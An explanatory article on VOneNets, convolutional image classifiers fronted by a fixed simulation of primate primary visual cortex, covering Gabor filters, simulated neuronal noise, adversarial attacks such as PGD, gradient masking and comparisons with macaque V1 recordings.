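# Simulating primary visual cortex at the front of convolutional networks, and whether it improves robustness to image perturbations

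## Image perturbations, convolutional networks and the primary visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes. Since 2020, researchers have replaced the first layer of some image-recognition networks, which is normally learned, with a fixed computer model of V1. Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced the best known of these hybrids, the VOneNet, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (2020). They reported that it made fewer mistakes than ordinary networks, both on images altered by an attacker and on images with common degradation such as blur.

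### What a convolutional network computes

An image-recognition network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, scores each category it was built to recognise, and returns the category with the highest score as its answer. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 categories, and networks usually receive its pictures at 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. CIFAR-10, a much easier collection, has ten categories and pictures 32 pixels across. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly.

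A convolutional network gets from the numbers to the scores in layers. Each layer holds a set of small grids of weights, the filters, which slide across the layer's input. At every position the network multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products:

$$r_k(i,j)=\sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_k(u,v,c)\;x(i+u,\,j+v,\,c)+b_k$$

Here $x$ is the image, $c$ runs over its colour channels, $w_k$ holds the weights of filter $k$, $b_k$ is a constant, and $r_k(i,j)$ is the filter's response at position $(i,j)$. A nonlinear step follows, usually one that sets negative responses to zero. For example, a filter might have weights of +1 in its left half and −1 in its right half. The two halves cancel over an evenly lit wall, but the response is large where a bright wall on the left meets a dark door on the right, so the filter detects vertical edges that are brighter on the left. The next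 layer applies the same operation to the resulting maps of responses. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes how processing local patches of an image in this way yields edges, textures and eventually objects.

Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's scores are on labelled pictures. The first layer still tends to turn out much the same across networks. Many of its filters resemble Gabor filters, striped patterns under a bell-shaped window that respond to edges of one orientation and width. Others have a centre of one sign and a surround of the opposite sign. The filters are small, 7 pixels across in ResNet50, the standard network on which much of the V1 work builds, and 11 in the older AlexNet.

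### Adversarial perturbations and common corruptions

An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to make a particular network fail. For example, ResNet50 labels one photograph of an Egyptian cat as a sleeping bag after a change too faint for a person to see. A common corruption is a degradation that does not depend on the network, such as fog in the same photograph. People can see the fog but usually still recognise the cat.

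*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes corruption robustness, which is a network's average accuracy over the image degradations it is likely to encounter, from adversarial robustness, which is its accuracy under the worst small change anyone could tailor to it. A defence can improve robustness to common perturbations even if it fails against adversarial attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence, which attackers had already bypassed, still made a network's predictions noticeably more stable under everyday perturbations.

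ImageNet-C is the usual benchmark for robustness to image corruptions. It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation pictures, which gives 75 altered versions of each.

| Category | Corruption types in ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
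| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Networks are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the aim is to test them on degradations they have not seen. Hendrycks and Dietterich score a network by its errors relative to AlexNet's on the same corruption. ResNet50 scored much better than AlexNet (76.7 against 100, where lower is better), but the improvement disappeared when they first subtracted each network's errors on clean images. Most of ResNet50's advantage came from its higher accuracy on clean images, and corruption reduced its accuracy by about as much as AlexNet's. The same caution applies to plain accuracy on corrupted images, which Dapello and colleagues report, because it combines a network's accuracy on clean images with the amount it loses.

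### Norms, budgets and grey levels

"Small change" needs a definition. Write $\delta$ for the list of differences between the altered image and the original, one for each colour value, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. Researchers use three ways of boiling that list down to one number:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|$$

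The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the L1 norm is the total size of all the changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest value of the chosen norm that an attack may reach, so it can only be interpreted if the norm is known. Changing one colour value from 0 to 1 has size 1 under all three norms. Changing all 150,528 values by 1/255 has size 1/255 under L∞, about 1.5 under L2 and about 590 under L1.

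An ordinary 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The fraction 1/255 appears often because it represents one step on that scale, or one grey level.

| L∞ budget | Largest change to a colour value | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1020 | a quarter of a grey level | weaker L∞ attack in Dapello and colleagues |
| 1/255 | one grey level | stronger L∞ attack in the same work |
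| 4/255 | four grey levels | usual test on ImageNet |
| 8/255 | eight grey levels | usual test on CIFAR-10 |

A change of 1/1020 is a quarter of a grey level, so rounding the altered image to whole grey levels, as any program does when it saves an 8-bit file, restores every original value. The attack therefore works only on a network that accepts unrounded numbers. The other budgets from the 2020 work are similarly small. Spread evenly over the image, its L2 budgets of 0.15 and 0.6 come to roughly 0.1 and 0.4 of a grey level per value, and its L1 budgets of 40 and 160 come to less than 0.1 and about 0.25.

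The two larger L∞ budgets are the conventions of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe in *RobustBench*. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors pick out the attacked images almost perfectly. This objection matters for protecting a deployed system, but less for a comparison with human vision, where the question is whether the network still recognises what a person can. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that norms have a more general weakness, since real attackers need not respect them. They defend using norms by arguing that a network that fails under these narrow rules will almost certainly fail under looser ones.

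### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to look for a harmful change within a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, for an L∞ budget, each step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

- $x$ is the original image, $x^{t}$ the altered image after $t$ steps, and $y$ the correct label.
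- $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which stay fixed during the attack.
- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, which records for every colour value how fast the loss rises as that value increases.
- $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry, and $\alpha$ is the step size.
- $S$ is the set of changes within the budget, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ (the projection) moves the result to the nearest image that the budget permits.

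With a budget of 4/255 and a step of 1/255, each step moves every colour value with a nonzero gradient by one grey level in the direction that raises the loss. After four moves in the same direction, a value reaches its limit, and the projection stops it from going further. For an L2 budget, the attacker follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change if its L2 length exceeds the budget.

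Many small steps work better than one large one because the gradient changes as the image does. The attacker can still get stuck at a local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were similar, so they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from networks that processed small images and had no internal noise, and the conjecture fails where gradients are misleading. In any case, PGD gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a better search might find harmful changes that PGD misses.

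### Attacks, defences and false robustness

PGD is a white-box attack, which means the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the network's outputs. If the network uses random noise, a white-box attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the values it will take next time. Security engineers give the attacker this much knowledge because of an old rule from cryptography that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret. Carlini and colleagues argue that the same standard applies to researchers who only want to measure the gap between human and machine vision, since they also need to know a network's greatest vulnerability.

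In an adaptive attack, the attacker works out why a standard method might fail against a particular defence and changes the method accordingly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they tested, most of which had already faced attacks that the defences' inventors considered adaptive. They tuned existing techniques more carefully to each defence, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks behind the RobustBench rankings, can therefore serve only as a common standard for comparison, and Croce and colleagues invite adaptive attacks on top of it.

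Defences often fail this way because of gradient masking, which means that harmful changes still exist but the gradient no longer points towards them. For example, if a network's scores are so extreme that the computed loss rounds to zero, the gradient is also zero and PGD makes no progress. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of those completely and one in part. They also listed warning signs, such as one big step beating many small ones, an attacker without gradients doing better than one with them, or accuracy staying above zero however large the budget. Passing such checks is weaker evidence than it looks, as *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) argues, and the defences it covers include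 ones that inject noise.

Noise deserves special care here because the V1 model adds it to every simulated neuron. Each pass through such a network gives a slightly different gradient, and an attacker who trusts a single pass partly follows the noise. The remedy is gradient averaging, which the literature calls expectation over transformation. If $r$ stands for one random draw of the noise, the attacker estimates the gradient of the average loss from $n$ independent draws:

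$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L_r(x)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L_{r_i}(x)$$

Averaging $n$ passes divides the random error by $\sqrt{n}$, so ten passes remove about two thirds of it. Averaging may still leave obstacles to an attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted the loss of a randomised defence around an image and found it full of spikes. Switching the randomness off smoothed the loss considerably but left a dip in which an attack could still get stuck. Gradient-free attacks are a standard check for masking and would be most useful on noisy networks, but Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that randomised networks were the most common kind on which these attacks fail.

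Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best, and the usual yardstick for others. Instead of minimising the loss on clean pictures, it minimises the loss on the worst picture within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In practice this means running PGD on the training images and training on the results, which is slow. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network under attack at roughly 8/255. By 2026 the most robust CIFAR-10 network listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reached 75% under AutoAttack at the same perturbation size. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, and the best scored 62% under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 80% on clean pictures. Across 30 adversarially trained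 ImageNet networks, Bunzel found that clean accuracy was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than with ordinary training of the same architecture. The protection carries over only partly to perturbations measured in norms that the training did not use.

### The primary visual cortex

The primary visual cortex (V1) lies at the back of the brain and receives signals from the retina through a relay, the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN). Each V1 neuron responds to light in only a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. Its response also depends on the orientation of edges in that patch, a property called orientation tuning. For example, a neuron that fires strongly for a vertical edge fires less as the edge tilts and hardly at all when it is horizontal. The neuron also responds best to stripes of a particular width, expressed as spatial frequency, the number of light-dark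 cycles per degree of visual angle. (A degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.) Physiologists have measured how these preferences vary across V1 in monkeys, and a computer model can use these measurements.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, recording from cats around 1960, distinguished simple cells from complex cells. A simple cell responds when the light and dark parts of a pattern fall on the right parts of its receptive field. If the pattern is a set of stripes, shifting it by half a cycle abolishes the response. A complex cell with the same preferred orientation responds wherever the stripes fall within its field. Simple cells supply most of V1's output to the next visual area, V2, although physiologists once thought they were only a step towards complex cells. Gabor filters model both types reasonably well when the stimuli are plain. Later models added operations,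 such as scaling a neuron's response by the activity around it, to account for behaviour that filters alone don't reproduce.

V1 neurons are also noisy. When a monkey sees the same image twice, the same neuron produces two different trains of spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal. Over repeated showings, the variance of the spike count roughly equals its mean, as in a Poisson process, so a neuron that averages four spikes will often fire two or six. In the recordings that Dapello and colleagues used, the mean response in a 25-millisecond window was 0.324 spikes, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.57, larger than the mean.

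The first layer of a trained convolutional network already partly resembles V1, because it contains filters similar to Gabor filters. But those filters cover a narrower range of sizes and stripe widths than V1 does, an ordinary first layer has nothing that corresponds to a complex cell, and the network, unlike V1, gives the same output every time it receives the same image. A V1 front end would remove these differences.

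One reason to expect a simulated primary visual cortex to help is that people cope with snow, blur and pixelation, and changes of a few grey levels do not make them mistake a cat for a sleeping bag. Dapello and colleagues infer from convolutional networks' failures that the networks rely partly on visual features that people do not use. The contrast with human vision has not been fully tested, because a white-box attack requires gradients, which nobody can compute through a human brain. Carlini and colleagues also point to evidence that some adversarial images fool people who have very little time to look.

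Greater robustness also would not prove that a network processes images the way people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images to which pairs of adversarially trained networks gave different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On images made to set a given network against another, that network predicted a person's choice about half the time, which is no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted it about 86% of the time.

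The VOneNet passes every image through a simulation of V1, with V1's range of filters, two types of cell and noise, before the ordinary trained layers. The hypothesis is that those layers will then have less access to the fragile features and will gain some of the stability of primate vision, though not fully human-like vision.

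## How the VOneBlock turns an image into simulated V1 responses

The VOneBlock is the model of V1 at the front of every VOneNet, and training does not change it. It works in three stages. First, a bank of Gabor filters measures how well each patch of the image matches a striped pattern. A nonlinear step then turns those measurements into the responses of simple and complex cells, and the last stage adds random noise. Neuroscientists call this sequence a linear-nonlinear-Poisson model, a standard simplified description of V1.

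### Earlier models of V1

All three stages are older than the VOneNet. In 1987 Judson Jones and Larry Palmer compared Gabor functions with the receptive fields of simple cells in cats, and *A metric model for the functional architecture of the visual cortex* (2018) reproduces one such recorded receptive field beside its best-fitting Gabor function. The formula for complex cells comes from Edward Adelson and James Bergen's 1985 model of motion perception. In 2005 Nicole Rust and colleagues developed a more general linear-nonlinear-Poisson model, with several filters per neuron, and fitted it to recordings from macaques.

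Object-recognition models also had V1 stages long before 2020. In Riesenhuber and Poggio's model, described by Serre and Riesenhuber (2004), each complex cell takes the largest response among a group of simple cells. If those simple cells share an orientation and position but differ slightly in spatial frequency, the complex cell tolerates small changes in an object's size. *A General Framework for Development of the Cortex-like Visual Object Recognition System* (2011) used Gabor filters of a single size, 7 pixels across, in four orientations. V1 is much more varied, and most of the work in building the VOneBlock went into matching that variety.

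In the nearest precursor to the VOneBlock, Zhe Li and colleagues (2019) trained a network on small greyscale images while pushing its internal responses towards those recorded from mouse V1. The network became more robust to noise and white-box attacks. Dapello and colleagues objected that mice see much less sharply than monkeys and people, so their V1 may serve other purposes. They also argued that when a whole set of responses shapes the training, nobody can tell which property of V1 helped. The VOneBlock's parts, by contrast, correspond to particular groups of neurons, and an experimenter can remove them one at a time.

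### Pixels and degrees

Take a photograph of a striped cat, 224 pixels on each side. Physiologists express the preferences of V1 neurons in degrees of visual angle, but a digital photograph has no size in degrees until somebody decides how large it appears to the viewer. Dapello and colleagues assumed 8 degrees, a little less than the width of a fist at arm's length, because earlier comparisons between networks and monkey brains had used that value. The picture then has 224/8 = 28 pixels per degree, and every measurement from a monkey can be converted to pixels:

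- A grating of 2 cycles per degree repeats every 14 pixels.
- A grating of 5.6 cycles per degree, the highest frequency in the block, repeats every 5 pixels.
- Each filter is 25 pixels wide, or about 0.9 degrees.

The limit of 5.6 cycles comes from the pictures and not from the monkeys. A pixel grid cannot represent stripes that repeat more often than every 2 pixels, which here means 14 cycles per degree, and stripes close to that limit come out badly. The block therefore leaves out the V1 cells that respond to the finest detail. (Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, later reduced the field to 7 degrees and raised the limit to 8 cycles.)

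The lowest frequency, 0.5 cycles per degree, also involves a compromise. One cycle takes up 56 pixels, but the filter is less than half that wide, so it looks like a soft blob or a single blurred edge with no visible stripes.

The assumed field of view matters most when researchers use the block on smaller pictures. If a picture 64 pixels wide spanned 8 degrees, it would have only 8 pixels per degree, and a grating of 5.6 cycles per degree would have to repeat every 1.4 pixels, which is too fine for the pixels to represent. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) assumed that pictures of this size show a narrower part of the visual world, spanning 2 degrees. This gives 32 pixels per degree, a resolution similar to that of the larger pictures.

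### The Gabor filters

Each filter is a grid of 25 by 25 weights, all of which follow from one formula:

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\exp\!\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_r^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{y_r^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right]\cos\!\left(2\pi f x_r+\varphi\right)$$

$$x_r=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta,\qquad y_r=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta,\qquad \sigma_x=\frac{n_x}{f},\qquad \sigma_y=\frac{n_y}{f}$$

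The cosine draws the stripes and the exponential is the bell-shaped window that fades them out. The coordinates $x_r$ and $y_r$ are the ordinary ones after a rotation, so that $x_r$ runs across the stripes and $y_r$ runs along them. Five numbers determine the filter:

- $\theta$ is the angle of the grating.
- $f$ is its spatial frequency.
- $\varphi$, the phase, sets where the light and dark stripes fall under the window. At 0° a light stripe sits in the centre, and at 90° the centre is a boundary between light and dark, so the filter responds to edges.
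- $n_x$ and $n_y$ give the size of the window across and along the stripes, measured in cycles of the grating.

Dapello and colleagues printed the cosine as $\cos(2\pi f+\varphi)$, without the position $x_r$. This must be a misprint, because the cosine would then have the same value at every pixel and the filter would have no stripes. The formulas in the 2011 recognition model and the MIT textbook chapter *Filter Banks* include the position inside the cosine.

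For example, when $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are zero, $f$ is 2 cycles per degree, $n_x$ is 0.4 and $n_y$ is 0.6, the stripes are vertical and repeat every 14 pixels. The window's standard deviation is 0.4/2 = 0.2 degrees (5.6 pixels) across the stripes and 8.4 pixels along them. The weights peak at the centre, cross zero 3.5 pixels to either side, and are −0.46 times the peak at 7 pixels. The filter therefore responds strongly to a light vertical bar about 7 pixels wide with darker fur on both sides.

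### Where the parameters come from

Dapello and colleagues drew the hundreds of values needed for each filter parameter at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in macaques. The orientation distribution comes from *The orientation and direction selectivity of cells in macaque visual cortex* (1982), by Russell De Valois, William Yund and Norva Hepler. The spatial frequency distribution comes from a companion study published the same year by De Valois, Duane Albrecht and Lisa Thorell. Both were measured in cells that serve the fovea, the centre of gaze, where vision is sharpest. The VOneBlock applies these values across the whole image, although a monkey's receptive fields grow larger away from the centre.

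The shape of the window follows Dario Ringach's measurements of simple cells (2002). The values of $n_x$ and $n_y$ are drawn as a pair because they are related within a cell. There was no distribution to copy for the phase, so all phases from 0° to 360° are equally likely.

Barbulescu and colleagues describe another link between the parameters. V1 cells with a high preferred frequency tend to have windows that span more cycles, and the sampling reproduces this correlation. Independent draws would produce some filters that combine a high frequency with a very small $n_x$ and others that combine a low frequency with a large one, but their bank contained neither. Because the size of the window is $n/f$, these missing filters would have had the smallest and largest receptive fields. Frequency and receptive-field size in the bank still each range over more than a factor of ten.

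After the draw, the weights never change. Training would otherwise adjust them to lower the loss on ImageNet, and the first layer would no longer be a model of V1. Fixed weights also make experiments easier to interpret, because when a researcher removes the high-frequency filters, the remaining filters cannot adapt to compensate. The layers after the block can still adapt, so each altered version needs its own training run.

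Dapello and colleagues kept colour processing separate by having each filter read only one of the image's three colour channels. As a result, no filter can subtract green from red, and the block has no counterpart to a cell that compares the two colours. For example, a red ball on grass produces an edge in the red channel and an opposite edge in the green channel. Different filters respond to the two edges, and only the trained layers can combine them.

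### Simple cells and complex cells

Let $L_\varphi$ be the response of a filter with phase $\varphi$ at one position. A simple cell keeps this number if it is positive and otherwise returns zero:

$$S=\max(0,\,L_\varphi)$$

A complex cell needs two filters that are identical except that their phases differ by 90°, which engineers call a quadrature pair. Its response combines the two:

$$C=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{L_\varphi^2+L_{\varphi+90^\circ}^2}$$

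This is the energy model, so called because the sum of squares measures the strength of the stripes regardless of their position. Suppose that the cat's fur has stripes of exactly the right width and orientation, and that the first filter gives 10 when it lines up with them perfectly. If the cat moves slightly and the stripes shift, the two filters change as the cosine and sine of the shift:

| Shift of the stripes | First filter | Second filter | Simple cell | Complex cell |
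|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7.1 |
| one sixth of a cycle | 5 | 8.7 | 5 | 7.1 |
| one quarter of a cycle | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7.1 |
| half a cycle | −10 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |

At 2 cycles per degree, half a cycle is 7 pixels, so a movement that small can reduce the simple cell's response to zero. The factor $1/\sqrt{2}$ makes the complex cell's response equal to the root mean square of the first filter's response over all shifts, which keeps the two cell types' responses on a similar scale.

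The table describes the ideal case, in which the window is wide enough for the two filters to be equally sensitive. This is very nearly true when $n_x$ is at least 0.3. At the lowest permitted value, 0.1, the window covers so little of a cycle that the two filters are no longer equally sensitive, and the complex cell's response varies by a factor of about 2.7 as a grating shifts. The narrowest complex cells are therefore only partly invariant to phase.

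The standard block has 256 simple-cell channels and 256 complex-cell channels. Each channel is one cell type with one set of Gabor parameters, repeated across the image. The block outputs both types of response because real simple cells also send signals to the next visual area.

### V1 noise

To match V1's noise, whose variance equals the mean spike count, the block needs responses in units of spikes. The numbers that come out of the Gabor filters have no such units. Dapello and colleagues therefore rescale each response $z$ to $az+b$, with $a$ and $b$ chosen to match two averages from recorded V1 neurons: 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds while the animal looks at an image, and 0.073 spikes without a stimulus. They add Gaussian noise whose variance equals the rescaled response, then undo the rescaling so that the trained layers receive numbers of a familiar size. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets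 Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, write the whole procedure as one formula, which is equivalent to

$$z_{\text{noisy}}=z+\frac{\sqrt{|az+b|}}{a}\,\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

where $\eta$ is a fresh random number, drawn separately for every simulated neuron on every pass.

The noise in this formula is very large. If the average response to a picture is $z=1$ and a blank grey picture gives $z=0$, then $b$ is 0.073 and $a$ is 0.324 − 0.073 = 0.251. For a neuron with the average response, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.324}$, or 0.57 spikes. Dividing by $a$ gives 2.3 on the original scale, more than twice the signal. A neuron with $z=0$ still has noise of about 1.1 because of its spontaneous activity. A neuron that responds ten times as strongly as the average has noise of about 6.4 against a signal of 10, so strong responses stand out from the noise better than weak ones.

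A network can still recognise the cat because it doesn't depend on any single neuron. The noise is independent across neurons, so averaging 100 neurons with similar responses reduces the noise to a tenth of a single neuron's. The trained layers can average over channels and neighbouring positions in this way.

The amount of noise relative to the signal depends on how long the brain is assumed to count spikes, and neuroscientists have not settled that question. The recordings give these averages for four windows, with the standard deviation following from the rule that variance equals the mean:

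| Time window | Mean response (spikes) | Spontaneous activity (spikes) | Standard deviation at the mean response | Standard deviation divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ms | 0.324 | 0.073 | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| 50 ms | 0.655 | 0.145 | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 100 ms | 1.05 | 0.29 | 1.02 | 1.0 |
| 200 ms | 1.38 | 0.58 | 1.17 | 0.9 |

Dapello and colleagues trained networks with all four time windows and found only small differences. They chose 25 milliseconds, the noisiest setting, because shorter windows gave slightly better accuracy under white-box attack. They present the VOneNet as a model of V1 that was not optimised for robustness. That is fair for the filters, whose parameters come from the physiology, but they did consider the robustness results when choosing the time window.

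### Why the noise is Gaussian

Real spike counts are whole numbers, and a Poisson distribution would describe them better than the Gaussian substitute does. At a mean of 0.324, a Poisson neuron fires no spikes 72% of the time, one spike 23% of the time, and two or more the rest of the time. The Gaussian has the same mean and variance, but it produces fractions of a spike, and at this mean about 28% of its draws are negative.

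The reason for accepting this is that the attacker needs gradients. If the block produced whole-number spike counts, a tiny change to a pixel would usually leave every count unchanged and occasionally make one jump. The gradient would then be zero almost everywhere, so Poisson noise would cause gradient masking.

With Gaussian noise, the response in spikes is $R+\sqrt{R}\,\eta$, where $R$ is the response before noise. Once the computer has drawn $\eta$, this is an ordinary smooth function of $R$, and its slope is

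$$1+\frac{\eta}{2\sqrt{R}}$$

Machine-learning researchers call this way of writing a random quantity the reparameterization trick. It lets an attacker compute gradients from the loss back to the pixels. The slope is correct on average but varies with the draw. At $R=0.324$ its standard deviation is 0.88, almost as large as its mean of 1. Averaging the gradient over ten passes reduces the standard deviation to 0.28. The spontaneous activity also helps here by keeping $R$ away from zero, where the slope would become infinite.

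The noise stays on during training and testing. A VOneNet can therefore give the same image slightly different scores each time it runs, and its accuracy is an average over random draws of the noise. Ablation experiments showed that most of its protection against white-box attacks depends on this noise.

### Joining the block to a trained network

The filters move across the image in steps of 4 pixels, so each channel produces a map of 56 by 56 responses. With 512 channels, the block turns the image's 150,528 numbers into about 1.6 million simulated V1 responses. The networks that follow take only 64 channels as input, so a transition layer reduces the number of channels. This layer is a convolution whose filters cover a single position, and it forms 64 weighted sums of the 512 responses at each of the 3,136 positions. It is the first layer that training can change, and its 32,768 weights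 determine how much each simulated neuron influences the rest of the network.

Dapello and colleagues built VOneNets from ResNet50, AlexNet and CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops whose stages correspond to areas of the primate visual system. In each case, they removed the layers that the new front end replaces:

| Base network | Layers removed |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | convolution, rectification, max pooling |
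| ResNet50 | convolution, batch normalisation, rectification, max pooling |
| CORnet-S | the same four as in ResNet50, then a second convolution, batch normalisation and rectification |

Rectification sets negative values to zero. Max pooling keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, and batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard range. CORnet-S lost more layers because its designers had already assigned all seven of those layers to V1. AlexNet needed an extra adjustment because its first convolution and pooling step shrink the picture eightfold, while the VOneBlock shrinks it only fourfold. Dapello and colleagues spread the reduction over three layers, each of which halves the picture, and used this modified AlexNet in their comparisons.

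The number of channels also could not be determined from physiology. Dapello and colleagues tried between 64 and 1,024 in VOneResNet50. More channels improved accuracy on clean and corrupted images, presumably because a larger sample covers more combinations of orientation, frequency and size. However, accuracy under white-box attack was highest with 64 or 128 channels. They chose 512 as a compromise between the benchmarks.

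### Training

Everything behind the VOneBlock learns in the usual way from the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The recipe for the 2020 networks was:

- random crops of 224 by 224 pixels, with random left-right flips
- colour values shifted and scaled to run from −1 to 1, so that mid-grey is zero
- 70 passes through the training pictures, in batches of 256
- stochastic gradient descent with momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0001 (a slight pull of all weights towards zero)
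- a learning rate, or step size, that started at 0.1 and fell to a tenth of its value every 20 passes

The training used no adversarial images and none of ImageNet-C's corruptions, and it needed only one or two graphics cards. But the block's noise in effect varies the training data, because the trained layers receive a different version of each photograph every time, even when the crop is the same.

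The ordinary ResNet50 went through the same procedure, so the procedure cannot explain a difference between it and VOneResNet50. But VOneResNet50's first stage also has eight times as many channels, filters 25 pixels wide instead of 7, added noise, and no max pooling or batch normalisation. Any of these differences might affect robustness, whether or not it makes the network more like V1. The experiment with channel numbers rules out the extra channels as the explanation, because the versions with the fewest channels resisted white-box attacks best.

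## Comparisons with neural recordings: do networks that resemble V1 resist perturbations better?

Dapello and colleagues compared 30 existing ImageNet networks and found that those whose internal responses best predicted the activity of macaque V1 neurons also tended to be the most accurate under white-box attack. This correlation led them to build the VOneNet.

### The correlation across 30 networks

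The recordings came from 102 V1 neurons in macaques that viewed 450 images of natural-looking textures and noise. No unit in a network corresponds to a particular neuron, so Dapello and colleagues used partial least squares regression to predict each neuron's responses from many units together. This method condenses the responses of thousands of units into a few combinations that vary along with the neurons' responses, then predicts each neuron from those combinations. They fitted the regression on nine tenths of the images and tested it on the rest, repeating the process until they had tested it on every image. V1 explained variance is the share of the variation in the neurons' responses that these predictions capture.

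Each network's robustness score was its average accuracy under three weak PGD attacks, with budgets of 1/1020 (L∞), 0.15 (L2) and 40 (L1). The attacks had to be weak because stronger ones push the accuracy of almost every ordinary network towards zero, which leaves no differences to correlate with similarity to V1. Three of the 30 networks were adversarially trained versions of ResNet50, and the rest came mostly from standard families such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet.

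| Comparison | Networks | Correlation (r) | Share of variation in common (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 30 | 0.85 | 72% |
| Accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy | 30 | 0.94 | 88% |
| Without the adversarially trained networks | 27 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Attacks four times as strong | 30 | 0.82 | 67% |

The second row rules out the explanation that networks which are good at recognising objects are simply better at everything. The third row excludes the three adversarially trained networks, which had the highest accuracy under attack and explained the most V1 variance, because three extreme points can inflate a correlation. Without them the correlation is weaker but still substantial. The last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because at four times the attack strength the 27 ordinary networks have little accuracy left to vary. The coefficient therefore probably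 reflects the gap between them and the three adversarially trained ones.

A correlation across networks can show that V1 explained variance helps predict which networks are robust, but not that making a given network more like V1 would make it more robust. The networks differ in depth, filter size and much else, and any of these differences might affect both measurements. Robustness could also make a network more like V1. The 30 networks are not independent, since many are closely related and nearly all were trained on the same photographs. The p-value for the first row (about 2 in a billion) therefore overstates the certainty of the correlation.

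The VOneBlock, which Dapello and colleagues left out of the correlation, explained 37.5% of the variance, more than any ordinary network and in the middle of the range for the adversarially trained ones. Its biological parameters seem to matter for this score, because a Gabor filter bank with the parameters of an earlier V1 study explained only 29.6%.

### Networks made robust by training

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, repeated the comparison with recordings of 166 other macaque neurons responding to 6,250 images, including natural scenes. They used the same three weak attacks to test 40 networks, 14 of which had been trained for robustness in some way. The correlation between accuracy under attack and the match to V1 was 0.77, so the original result doesn't depend on one set of neurons or on textures.

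They measured the match slightly differently, dividing the correlation between a neuron's predicted and recorded responses by the square root of the neuron's reliability, meaning how consistently it responds to the same image. For a neuron with the median reliability of 0.428, a raw correlation of 0.33 becomes 0.33/0.654, or about 0.50. The correction avoids penalising a network for variation in the responses that no model could predict from the image.

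The study's comparison of networks that share an architecture is more informative. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet50 and ResNet18 both predicted V1 better than their ordinary counterparts. This intervention runs in the opposite direction from the VOneNet, because the networks were trained for robustness, without neural data, and their match to V1 improved. The match improved as the L2 budget used in training rose to 0.5. Larger budgets improved it no further, although they should make a network resist larger attacks.

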